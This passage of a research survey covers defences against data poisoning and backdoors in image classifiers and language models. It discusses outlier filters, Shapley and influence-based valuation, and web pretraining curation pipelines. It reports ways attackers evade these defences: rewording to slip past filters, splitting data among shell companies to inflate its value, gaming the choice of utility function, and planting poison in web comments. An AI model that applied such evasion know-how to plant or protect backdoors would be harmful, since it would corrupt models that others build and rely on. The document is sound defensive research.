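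The researchers ran each detector on the instructions, on the responses and on both together, and set it to flag 2% of the examples. Five of the nine combinations caught no poison. The best combination was CVDD run on the responses. CVDD learns a description of normal text and measures departures from it. It caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poison. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.378, compared with about 0.02 for flagging 2% of the examples at random.

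The 40% detection rate reported for another detector, DATE, is misleading because the poisoned instructions followed a fixed template and the researchers removed duplicate texts before running the detectors. The published figures are consistent with DATE catching two of only five distinct poisoned instructions. If so, removing duplicates also hid one of the clearest signs of the attack, the same request appearing in many contributions. Counting repetitions first might have exposed the attack, though an attacker could respond by varying the wording.

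### Newer filters and attackers who know them

GradSentry, Zhao and colleagues' filter for language model fine-tuning, scores each example without comparing it with others. It calculates the example's gradient in the model's output layer and measures whether the gradient is concentrated in a few directions or spread across many. If *p*ⱼ is the share of the *j*-th strongest direction among the top 16, the score is −Σ*p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ / log 16. It is 0 when one direction has the entire share and 1 when all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score higher because the model learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor from them.

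In tests with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of backdoor, GradSentry caught all the poisoned examples, and no attack succeeded afterwards. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example and filtered each dataset of up to 5,000 examples in under four minutes. When there was no poison, it kept 97% of the data on average, but only 89% of the dataset where clean and poisoned scores overlapped most.

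The filter also caught all the poison when the attacker knew the method and added normal-looking text to dilute the signal. But all five attacks made the model add the same kind of malicious link to its answers, and Zhao and colleagues think this link produces the distinctive gradient. The tests therefore don't show whether the filter would catch a backdoor with more ordinary output. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who directly optimises the poison to get a low score, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

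Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a small amount of poison must push the model repeatedly in the same direction for an attack to work, so the poisoned examples should have something in common. Their filter for images paired with text, *TraceGuard*, searches for repeated phrases and for pairs whose image resembles one group of examples while the text resembles another. It ranks the data by several such measures, finds examples that rank highly on more than one, and sets how many to remove without requiring the amount of poison as an input.

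Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. But in one case it removed 91% of the poison and the attack success rate still rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the poison the filter had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison left 1.55%.

Attackers who knew the filter did better still. Using two alternative wordings cut its recall against one backdoor to 12.67%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. Against another backdoor, changing both images and text cut recall to 1% but also weakened the attack, lowering its success rate without any defence from 87.4% to about 8%. The best a filter can do against an informed attacker is to make evasion weaken the attack in this way, and it did so much less in the first case.

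TraceGuard also has trouble with rare poison. In tests of one attack at different poisoning rates, it missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. On data with no poison, it discarded 5% to 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of a mixed collection, where clean examples from different sources can share patterns too.

### When filtering is worth its cost

Outlier filtering is easiest to justify for a simple classifier with well-separated classes, such as one built on features from a trusted pretrained network. Distance filters take little compute there, and the developer can use clean data to estimate in advance how much damage an attack could still do after filtering. Gradient filtering is also reasonable when fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples from strangers. It takes a few minutes and discards perhaps 3% of the data, which is acceptable even if an informed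 attacker might get through. Filtering is much harder to justify for huge web collections, where a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor but too few to form a noticeable group.

Filtering also harms mainly rare cases. Suppose a filter discards ten of the steel plant's 20 training photographs of hairline cracks. By the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the training set could then tolerate only about two poisoned examples aimed at cracks, down from about four, so cracks would be easier to attack. With a dataset this small, someone should check the flagged photographs before they are deleted. If the filter flags 5% of the training set, checking them at a minute each would take less than seven hours.

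## Scoring examples by their value or influence

Data valuation scores each training example by how much it helps or harms the model, and a developer can discard the examples with the lowest scores. The usual scores measure an example's effect on accuracy on clean inputs. A backdoor hardly changes that accuracy, so a poisoned example can look mildly useful. Once a defender knows of an input on which the model misbehaves, similar calculations can find much of the poison, but they take a lot of computing and some also flag many clean examples. If a developer pays contributors according to the scores, the contributors have a reason to manipulate the scores.

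### What the scores measure and what they cost

Valuation methods usually start from a utility function, *U*(*S*), which is the quality of the model that results from training on a set of examples *S*. Most developers use accuracy on a validation set. The simplest score is the leave-one-out value, the difference that one example makes when all the others are already there:

*U*(all examples) − *U*(all examples except *i*)

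To calculate each example's influence exactly, a developer trains one model on all the data, then one more model for each example with that example left out. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), training a small network on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 took 108.5 seconds. At that speed, training the 50,000 leave-one-out models one after another would take about two months.

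Leave-one-out values have a weakness when examples duplicate each other. If two photographs teach the model the same thing, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a value of zero. Data Shapley avoids this by averaging over many situations. Imagine that the developer adds the examples to an empty training set in a random order and retrains the model after each one. An example's Shapley value is the average change in utility at the moment it joins, over all possible orders. In the notation of Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, the formula is

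SV(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *U*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *U*(*S*) ],

where *n* is the number of examples and the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is the change in utility when *i* joins them.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. It is the only rule with four properties that make it attractive for paying people who contribute data. An example that never changes the utility gets a value of zero, and interchangeable examples get equal values. If the developer adds two utility functions together, each example's value under the combined function is the sum of its values under the two. The values of all the examples sum to the total improvement over a model with no data.

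An exact calculation requires a model for every possible subset of the data, or 2^*n* models for *n* examples. For CIFAR-10, that number has more than 15,000 digits. According to Lin and colleagues, the number of models required by the best approximation before theirs still grew slightly faster than *n*, so that method took no less computation than leave-one-out.

Influence functions avoid the retraining. When training ends, the examples' pulls on the model's weights roughly balance. Removing one example upsets the balance, and the weights settle in a slightly different place. An influence function estimates this shift from the finished model. The predicted change in the loss on a test input *z* after removing training example *i* is

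∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*i*).

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, and *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss with respect to every pair of weights. A positive result means removing the example would raise the loss on *z*, so the example supports the model's current answer.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, write that scoring the whole training set requires one inversion of *H* and one gradient per example. This is quick for a small linear model. For a network with 10 million weights, *H* has 100 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

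### A backdoor with a positive value

An invented example shows what these scores do with a backdoor. Suppose the steel plant has three batches of photographs and scores each batch as if it were a single example. Batches A and B are clean. Batch P comes from the dishonest supplier, and some of its photographs show scratched sheets with a chalk mark and the label "sound". The engineers train a model on every combination of batches and measure its accuracy on clean photographs. The last column, which they would normally not have, gives its accuracy on scratched sheets with a chalk mark:

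| Training data | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy on chalk-marked scratched sheets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A or B | 70% | 70% |
| A and B | 90% | 90% |
| P | 60% | 50% |
| P with A or B | 75% | 20% |
| A, B and P | 90% | 10% |

The batches can join in six orders. On clean photographs, P adds 10 points when it comes first (from 50 to 60), 5 when it comes second (from 70 to 75) and nothing when it comes last. Each case occurs in two of the six orders, so P's Shapley value is (10 + 5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 5. A and B get 17.5 each, and the three values add up to 40, the full improvement from 50% to 90%. P's leave-one-out value is 90 − 90 = 0.

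By these scores, P is less useful than the other batches but not harmful, because most of its photographs are not poisoned and the model learns something about steel from them. A rule that discards examples with negative values would keep P. A stricter rule that discards the lowest-ranked examples would remove it here, because there are only three batches. A large collection usually contains many redundant clean examples with values close to zero, and the stricter rule would remove those before P.

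Now suppose the engineers learn about the chalk mark and use the last column as the utility. P makes no difference when it comes first, because a model trained on P alone still guesses. It lowers the utility by 50 points when it comes second (from 70 to 20) and by 80 when it comes last (from 90 to 10). Its Shapley value is (0 − 50 − 80) ÷ 3, or about −43, while A and B each get about +2. The same formula and data now identify the poison clearly, because the utility measures the harm the attacker intended.

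### Why removing one poisoned example may change nothing

Even with the right utility, leave-one-out can fail if the poison is redundant. Suppose the supplier also sends batch Q, a copy of P that has no further effect once P is in the training set. Removing only one of the two leaves the backdoor intact, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero on the chalk-marked sheets. Each has a Shapley value of −15, because it does damage in the orders where it comes before the other. That is still the lowest score in the dataset, but much closer to zero than the −43 P had without Q. The clean batches now get −5 each, since the backdoor works better in a model that has learned more.

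Lin and colleagues found this redundancy in a real network. They put 50 poisoned images with a trigger into CIFAR-10 and trained models on random subsets of the data. Removing up to half of the training set, and with it about half of the poison, had no effect on the backdoor, which weakened only when the subsets were smaller still. Khaddaj and colleagues' measure of feature strength failed at first for the same reason.

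In a harder test with only 20 poisoned images, Lin and colleagues used influence functions to rank all the training images by their effect on 20 triggered test images. Only two of the poisoned images appeared in the top 190. A better approximation would not have solved the problem, because the true leave-one-out effect of many poisoned images was nearly as small as that of clean images. The researchers measured this by retraining the network without individual images, including each of the poisoned ones.

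Small effects are also hard to separate from chance. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks on two sets of handwritten characters, each with about 1,000 training examples or fewer, and compared the scores from pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The correlation between the two networks' leave-one-out values was 0.04 on one dataset and 0.01 on the other. For influence functions, it was 0.02 and zero. The highest-scoring tenths of the examples for the two networks overlapped by only 12% to 27%, where chance alone would give about 10%.

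The version of TracIn that uses saved copies of the model from several stages of training was much more stable, with a correlation between networks of about 0.8 on both datasets. At each stage, it compares the gradients of a training example and the test input, and adds up the results. K and Søgaard then planted backdoors and averaged each method's scores over 20 networks. On triggered inputs, TracIn gave the poisoned examples more influence than the clean ones on both datasets, while influence functions did so on only one. These were two-class problems with 100 poisoned examples in the first dataset, a far larger share than the 20 in 50,000 that Lin and colleagues used, so the results are weak evidence about rare poison.

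### Scoring by distance from clean data

Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, avoid asking how an example affects a model. They compare the training set with a clean validation set and score each training example by how much it contributes to the difference between them. The measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one pile of earth into the shape of another with the least work. In LAVA, the piles are the two datasets, and the cost of matching a training example with a validation example has two parts:

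- *Features.* Two images that look different to a network are far apart. The researchers train this network on the validation set.
- *Labels.* Two labels are far apart if the images that carry them look different overall. "Cat" is closer to "dog" than to "lorry".

An example has a low value if giving it more weight would increase the total cost. Standard software calculates the distance once and produces all the values as a by-product, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

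A picture of a lorry with a trigger and the label "airplane" looks unlike the clean airplanes, and its label is far from that of the clean lorries it resembles. LAVA can therefore give it a low value even if it has no effect on clean accuracy. This makes the method closer to the outlier filters and label checks than to Data Shapley. Its advantage over those filters and checks is that its reference images come from a validation set separate from the training set, so the poison can't distort them if the validation set is clean.

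In the main backdoor test, 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carried a square trigger and the label "airplane". The lowest-ranked 20% of the training set contained at least 80% of the poisoned images. Most of the other valuation methods in the test did worse, beginning to weaken the attack only after removing more than 13,000 images. But the lowest-ranked 20% is 10,000 images, and at most 2,500 of them can be poisoned, so at least three quarters of the images the developer would discard are clean.

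In the same study, accidental damage was much easier to find than deliberate poisoning. When Just and colleagues added strong noise to 12,500 images, as a faulty sensor might, LAVA found all of them within the first 15,000 images it flagged. In another test, they blended a picture of a cat into 50 images of frogs without changing the labels, so that a model would classify that cat as a frog. To catch 40 of the 50, LAVA had to discard 11,000 images. Discarding that many at random would have caught about 11. The removal lowered the model's confidence that the cat was a frog to below 40%, but it meant discarding more than a fifth of the data.

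The tests used 10,000 validation images. Just and colleagues consider this affordable, citing a crowdsourcing price of 12 dollars per 1,000 labels. LAVA still did better than the other methods when each had only 500 validation images. The researchers warn that LAVA could be vulnerable to existing attacks that manipulate how similar poisoned data is to clean data. A correctly labelled photograph of a sound sheet with a faint chalk mark would be a difficult case, because it differs little from the clean photographs in its class.

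### Working back from a bad prediction

A defender who has seen the model make a suspicious mistake can use that mistake as the utility. The defender is then asking which training examples caused this prediction, as in the last column of the steel plant's table.

Lin and colleagues designed a method for such cases that measures the average marginal effect, which is the average change in a chosen prediction when an example joins a random subset of the training data. They choose a probability at random, such as 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and include each example with that probability. They then train a model on the resulting subset and record how strongly it makes the suspicious prediction. After repeating this many times, they fit a regression that estimates every example's effect at once. If the probabilities are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value.

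Using subsets of different sizes solves the redundancy problem, because some contain so little poison that one more poisoned image matters. The regression saves computing by assuming that only a few examples, *k*, affect the prediction, so the number of models it needs is proportional to *k* log *n*. To limit false alarms, the researchers add dummy variables that can't affect the model and flag only examples whose estimated effects stand out from those of the dummies.

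With 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the method used about 2,500 models, or roughly three days of training at the speed mentioned earlier. On average, 95.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned, and it found 58.8% of the poison, or about 12 of the 20. This is far better than the two in 190 that influence functions found in the same data. But about eight poisoned images remain, and the experiment with 50 poisoned images showed that a backdoor can survive removing half of them. The researchers also chose the number of models using the true number of poisoned images, which a defender wouldn't know.

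The method can distinguish between attackers. In one test, a training set contained three backdoors, each with 20 poisoned images and a trigger in a different place. Given an image with one of the triggers, the method identified the poisoned images for that backdoor with at least 96% precision. A detector based on clustering put nearly all the poisoned images from the three attacks in one group, together with many clean images. Investigators would need this kind of detail to work out which supplier planted a backdoor.

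If the data come from many contributors, scoring whole groups of them first can save time. Lin and colleagues sorted about 307,000 Amazon reviewers into 308 groups, with 15 poisoned accounts in two of the groups. They looked for harmful groups, then for harmful accounts within them. With 1,588 models, they found 60% of the poisoned accounts with almost no false alarms. Scoring all the accounts individually with the same number of models found none.

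#### Changing the bad example

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, get better results from influence functions by watching how the scores change. They need one test input that the backdoor has affected, and they don't need to know the trigger. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the influence of every training example on the bad prediction.
2. Alter the test image by blurring it, rotating it or changing its colours, and pair it with a random label. Then calculate the influences again.
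3. Repeat this with many different alterations. Flag the training examples whose influence falls sharply almost every time.
4. Remove the flagged examples and train a new model.

The alterations break the connection between the test image and the poison, so the poisoned examples' influence falls consistently. A clean example's influence may rise or fall from one alteration to the next, so it is unlikely to fall sharply every time. Changing both the label and the picture is useful, because changing only the label found most of the poison in most tests but flagged many more clean images, and changing only the picture missed much of the poison.

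The researchers tested a small visible patch, a faint pattern spread across the whole image, and Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack on a single test image. They tried each attack on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. After they removed the flagged examples and retrained, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six tests. The next best methods, activation clustering and a standard influence function, got it below 5% in three.

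Most of the examples it flagged were clean, though, with precision between 2.1% and 37.3%. Against the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, it found all 500 poisoned images but flagged about 3,800 images in total. That loss is tolerable in a dataset of 50,000, and the new models were nearly as accurate as before. In a test with larger photographs and the visible patch, precision rose from 49% with one known bad prediction to 67% with ten.

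In one case, recall was a poor guide to whether the defense worked. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing them stopped the attack completely. When the researchers removed the other 80.6% instead, the attack still succeeded every time. Yang and colleagues had also found that an attack on a single image can depend entirely on a small part of the poison. The faint-pattern attack, by contrast, kept working until nearly all of its poison was removed. A defender therefore has to retrain the model and test it again on the bad input, because the number of poisoned examples found doesn't show whether the attack still works.

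The search can fail if a defender starts from a known poisoned training image instead of a bad prediction. When tested against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, this approach left the attack success rate at 100%. Li and colleagues explain that poisoned examples affect one another less than they collectively affect the target.

All this happens after someone has noticed the attack. The engineers at the steel plant could start the search once a scratched sheet with a chalk mark had passed inspection and a customer had complained. They could also find such a case by testing the model, if they happened to try the right kind of mark.

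#### Rescaling the estimates

Rubinstein and Hopkins address a different weakness of influence functions, which tend to underestimate the effect of removing an example. The standard formula uses the Hessian of the full training set, but removing an example also changes the Hessian. This matters most when a model has many weights relative to the number of examples. Their rescaled influence function recalculates the Hessian without the removed example. For linear classifiers, this amounts to dividing the standard estimate by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the fit depends on that example alone. The corrected estimate is about 11% larger when *h* is 0.1 and ten times as large when *h* is 0.9.

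In one poisoning test, a linear classifier learned to tell pictures of lorries from pictures of cars. For each of several test images, the researchers added the image to the training set with the wrong label and predicted how much removing it would change the model's score for that same image. They then retrained the model without it to measure the actual change. The standard influence function usually predicted too small a change, while the rescaled version was close. A defender who relied on the standard estimate could conclude that such an example was harmless.

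This result is narrower than the others. The researchers tested how well they could predict the effect of a known poisoned example, without having to search for it. Each test used a single poisoned example with no trigger. The rescaled method estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its members, and the proof of its accuracy assumes that different examples affect the model in largely separate ways. Many poisoned examples with the same trigger would strain that assumption. Rubinstein and Hopkins recommend their method as a replacement for standard influence functions but do not expect it to be a secure general defence.

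### Splitting and copying data to raise its value

Data values become a target of attack when they determine who gets paid or whose data a developer keeps. Developers often score whole suppliers instead of single examples, treating each supplier as one participant in the Shapley calculation. Lee and colleagues showed that a supplier can raise its score under this rule by splitting its data among several false identities, which they call a shell company attack.

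Suppose a model's accuracy is 50% with no data, 80% with one batch, 86% with two and 89% with three, whichever batches they are. One supplier owns two batches, and a rival owns the third. If each supplier counts as one participant, the larger one adds 36 points when its data is added first and 9 when it is added second, so its value is the average, 22.5. The rival's value is 16.5. If the larger supplier registers its batches under two company names, there are three equal participants with a value of 13 each. The larger supplier's total rises to 26 and its rival's falls to 13, although nobody has added any data. Lee and colleagues proved that splitting raises a supplier's total value on average when each additional batch brings a smaller gain and the gains level off, as in this example.

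They also demonstrated the attack on an image generator fine-tuned on the logos of four brands, with 30 images from each. They divided the credit for each generated logo among the brands. When they split Google's and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10 for each brand, both brands' shares rose. Google and Sprite even received more credit than Vodafone for images made with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

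Their fix, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, calculates a value for each example and gives a supplier the sum of its examples' values. In the invented case, the larger supplier gets 26 whether it registers one company or two. Lee and colleagues proved that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of the four Shapley properties and also makes a group's value independent of how the other data are grouped. They also showed how to approximate the sum directly, using a number of utility calculations that grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. This is still a lot of work for a large network, because each calculation requires training a model.

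The repair makes payments fairer, but a poisoned batch with a positive value on clean data would still earn money. The repair also doesn't reveal who owns the companies, so a developer who finds harmful data from one of them and wants to exclude the supplier still has to find out which other names the supplier uses.

Contributors can also still copy other people's data. In the steel example without P, A and B have a Shapley value of 20 each. If someone submits a copy of B, the original and the copy get 10 each, although the copier has contributed nothing. Adding up individual values doesn't change this, and Lee and colleagues describe it as an open problem. They suggest removing duplicates before calculating the values, which works only if the developer can recognise them. Leave-one-out values can discourage contributors from duplicating their own data under certain conditions, but they don't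 stop someone who only copies from others.

### Choosing the utility to suit the answer

The person who calculates the scores can manipulate them too. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) examine the family of scores that includes leave-one-out and Data Shapley. They argue that the machine-learning task rarely determines the utility function completely. Someone has to decide how to convert a model's performance into a number, how to weigh false alarms against missed cases, and how to handle very small training sets. Different choices can be equally defensible and still change the values considerably without changing the final model.

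Small subsets of the training data are a problem for Data Shapley because it gives every subset size the same total weight, including sizes too small to train on sensibly. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a standard regression with 100 variables, which has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. An analyst could switch to another kind of regression for these subsets, or treat them as having no value. One software package ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default, and users may not notice.

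The steel plant's table shows how this can raise a poisoned batch's score. Suppose the engineers decide that one batch is too little to train on, and assign every model trained on a single batch the 50% accuracy of an untrained model. The model trained on all three batches does not change, but P's Shapley value on clean photographs rises from 5 to 8.3, and the values of A and B each fall from 17.5 to 15.8. P now adds 25 points when it comes second, because adding it makes the training set large enough to use.

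Diehl and Wilson describe methods that take little computation to search a set of plausible utility functions for the one that most favours a chosen group. They measure success partly by the share of the group that remains after a developer discards the lowest-valued data. A dishonest analyst could therefore protect a poisoned source from such a filter and still defend every choice as reasonable. Even an honest analyst may have no principled way to choose one utility function over another.

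Repeating the valuation with other models and test sets would show which scores depend on these choices. Diehl and Wilson cite a study that did this, but they say most studies skip it, probably because even one valuation takes a lot of computation. For a small fine-tuning set, the extra computation may be acceptable. The steel plant's engineers would still need at least one test set with chalk marks for P's score to turn negative.

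## Curating web text and images for pretraining

Calculating a value or an influence score for every page of a web-scale collection would take far too much computing, so developers use fixed rules, deduplication and small classifiers designed to remove spam, repetition and badly written text. Together these tools discard most of the web, including most of the poison, but in tests they discarded comparable harmless text almost as often. The quality filters usually remove gibberish, but a page with a fluent false claim is about as likely to be kept as it would be without the claim.

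### From web pages to a training set

Companies rarely publish how they curate their pretraining data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the whole process for its Olmo 3 language models. Their training collection, Dolma 3, contains 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters of these come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the researchers reduced in several steps:

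| Step | Fault it targets | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the text | Page code and other clutter | 252.6 billion |
| Apply rules and a language filter | Spam, fragments, strings of symbols, repetition, other languages | 38.8 billion |
| Remove exact copies | The same page crawled again | 12.8 billion |
| Remove near-copies | The same text with a different header or footer | 9.8 billion |
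| Cut repeated passages | Boilerplate inside pages | 9.7 billion |

The rules drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, as well as very short or very long pages. They also drop pages with too many symbols, too few letters, heavy repetition or common spam phrases. A small classifier then identifies each page's language, and only English pages stay.

Exact copies are easy to find because identical texts produce identical hashes (short codes calculated from the text). To find near-copies, the software breaks each document into small pieces. The similarity of two documents is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces across both. Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion documents is infeasible, so a technique called MinHash first finds groups that are likely to be similar, and the software calculates exact similarities only within those groups. It keeps the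 most recently crawled version from each group. Finally, it removes extra copies of repeated passages that are at least 500 bytes long (about 500 characters of English).

A quality classifier then scores the remaining pages. The researchers trained it to distinguish ordinary web text from examples of the text they wanted, mostly chatbot conversations and answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality bands. The training set excludes pages in the lowest bands and can repeat those in the highest. In one example, it leaves out the worst 40% of pages and includes each of the best 5% seven times.

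The developers designed these steps to deal with faults that nobody introduced to influence a model. Deduplication hinders an attacker who publishes one page many times, but repeating the best pages could help an attacker whose text scores well. In that example, 36 poisoned pages in the top band would appear 252 times. That is about the number of poisoned documents Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, though copies may affect a model less than distinct documents do.

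### How much injected text would survive

Many websites publish text that their owners didn't write, such as readers' comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poisoned text posted in comments would reach a training set. To avoid harming real websites, they worked on archived copies, replacing existing comments with their own and running the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The inserted comments were question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words.

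The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The first comes from a scan of 181,857 pages, of which 3.4% showed signs of a comment section. The last combines the pass rates of three kinds of filter. Out of a million crawled pages, the numbers fall like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
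|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Removing duplicate documents made no difference, as one would expect, because two different articles with the same comment are not duplicate pages. Cutting repeated passages would probably not have helped either, because 37.5 words is roughly half the 500-byte minimum.

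The result, about 0.13%, is twice the share of Dolma 3's documents that come from Wikipedia, which earlier poisoning research had concentrated on. The comparison shows how much of the web is exposed, but not how much an attacker would control, because reaching 0.13% would require commenting on every page in the crawl that has a comment section.

The filters hardly distinguished the inserted comments from the originals. Once the text was extracted, 5.5% of pages with inserted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of page with its natural comments. The pipeline therefore rejected 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but it also rejected 92.8% of the pages without poison. At that rate, 550 out of 10,000 poisoned pages would still pass.

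Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments weren't significantly more likely to survive filtering. A likely reason is that the filters score whole pages, and other people wrote most of each page, so the quality of a comment has little effect on the score.

Outsiders can also put text on other people's pages through advertisements, but the researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. Advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the text outside those frames came from an advertiser.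 Advertising networks built these frames for their own purposes, and protecting training data is a side effect.

### Limits of an estimate from one pipeline

Some of the assumptions make the 0.13% estimate too high. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only these pages, and they passed the filters as often as the rest, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would also delete some of the comments. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that websites may have protections that an archived page doesn't show.

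They also acknowledge that they tested only one set of quality filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, show how much that can matter. They collected 2,000 texts and code samples from Poison Fountain, the protest project that feeds faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. Human annotators checked 322 of them and found false facts, broken logic or misused programming commands in 68%. The researchers then ran the material through reconstructions of published pipelines. Three of these, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, turn Common Crawl into training text:

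| Text | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 | Survives DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The same poison was 500 times as likely to survive the most permissive pipeline as the strictest. Graf and colleagues' pass rate of 5.5% could therefore be much too high or much too low for another developer. The percentages in the table can't simply replace it, though, because a Poison Fountain page is entirely poison, while a comment shares its page with an article.

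In the table, FineWeb and C4 keep a larger share of the poison than of ordinary pages, mainly because only 28% of the unfiltered pages are in English. Technical documentation is a more informative comparison, since most Poison Fountain text takes that form. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounts for 97% of the removals, and it also removes genuine manuals. DCLM's figure is low because the pipeline rejects nearly everything, including almost 99% of a sample that FineWeb's developers had already selected as good, so it isn't evidence that DCLM detects errors.

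Quality classifiers can keep poisoned text at a higher rate than ordinary text. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's classifier by itself, 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text scored above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from the crawl. Classifiers of this kind measure how closely a text resembles good writing, so a well-written manual scores highly even if it contains a false instruction.

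Faulty code was even harder to remove. The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Two thirds of the checked samples contained errors before filtering, and almost the same proportion did afterwards. The test assumes that the samples would reach GitHub, because StarCoder2 draws on code repositories, not web pages.

Poison Fountain has no demonstrated effect on a model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from three published attacks that do work. They paired each poisoned text with its clean original. The survival rates of the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in one attack the poisoned version sometimes had the higher rate.

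Some of this material has already reached public collections. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl archived 564 distinct documents from three websites that serve generated text to crawlers. The researchers also searched 443 million documents in FineWeb's released dataset and found one page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. One page is very unlikely to harm a model, but its presence confirms that text made to obstruct AI companies can pass through a real pipeline.

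### Evidence that poison fails

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) report the best result for a quality classifier in *Winter Soldier*. They used poison to let the owner of a dataset find out whether someone had trained a model on it. The owner adds texts that teach the model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. The method worked with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned, but a standard quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every poisoned text as low quality.

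The poisoned texts were jumbles of unrelated words and symbols. The researchers hadn't tried to make them inconspicuous, and they expect that further work could make such poison harder to notice. They also give no figure for how much ordinary text the classifier would reject. The experiment shows that curation can stop an attack that produces gibberish. Some attacks do so because an optimisation program chooses the words for their effect on the model rather than their meaning. The experiment provides little evidence about whether curation would stop readable text written by a person or a language model.

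Even poison that survives curation may have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a model of the same size when poison made up 0.1% of its training tokens.

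The researchers next fine-tuned all the models on clean examples of conversation and safe behaviour, as developers do to make a chatbot. The increase in bias at 1.3 billion parameters shrank to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias, and the 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. For the largest model, the remaining increase was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three poison rates, although the highest rate was a hundred times the lowest. If the poison were still having a substantial effect, one would expect the bias to increase with the poison rate.

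This result is encouraging for opinions that a model expresses openly, at least in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. It doesn't apply to backdoors, which can survive later training on clean data, as Hu and colleagues' backdoors did.

### Rewriting instead of selecting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. They do this to improve quality, but rewriting could also destroy poison that depends on exact wording. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what remained of four kinds of poison, with about 250 to 310 pages for each:

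- *Gibberish after a trigger.* Only 1.2% of the pages still contained both the trigger and the gibberish.
- *Repeating the user's words after a trigger.* The exact repetition survived on 1.0% of the pages.
- *Harmful answers after a trigger.* The answers survived on 70% of the pages, but the trigger survived on only 6.7%.
- *False or biased claims.* These survived on 65.3% of the pages.

The paraphrasing model treats a strange string of characters as a mistake and omits or replaces it. But a good paraphrase preserves the meaning of the text, including a claim that one company's aircraft are better than another's. Paraphrasing is therefore a reasonable defence against unusual triggers but a poor one against misinformation.

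Without the trigger, the harmful answers no longer teach a hidden behaviour, but they may still teach the model to answer dangerous questions. A developer is more likely to notice this, because it would show up in ordinary safety tests.

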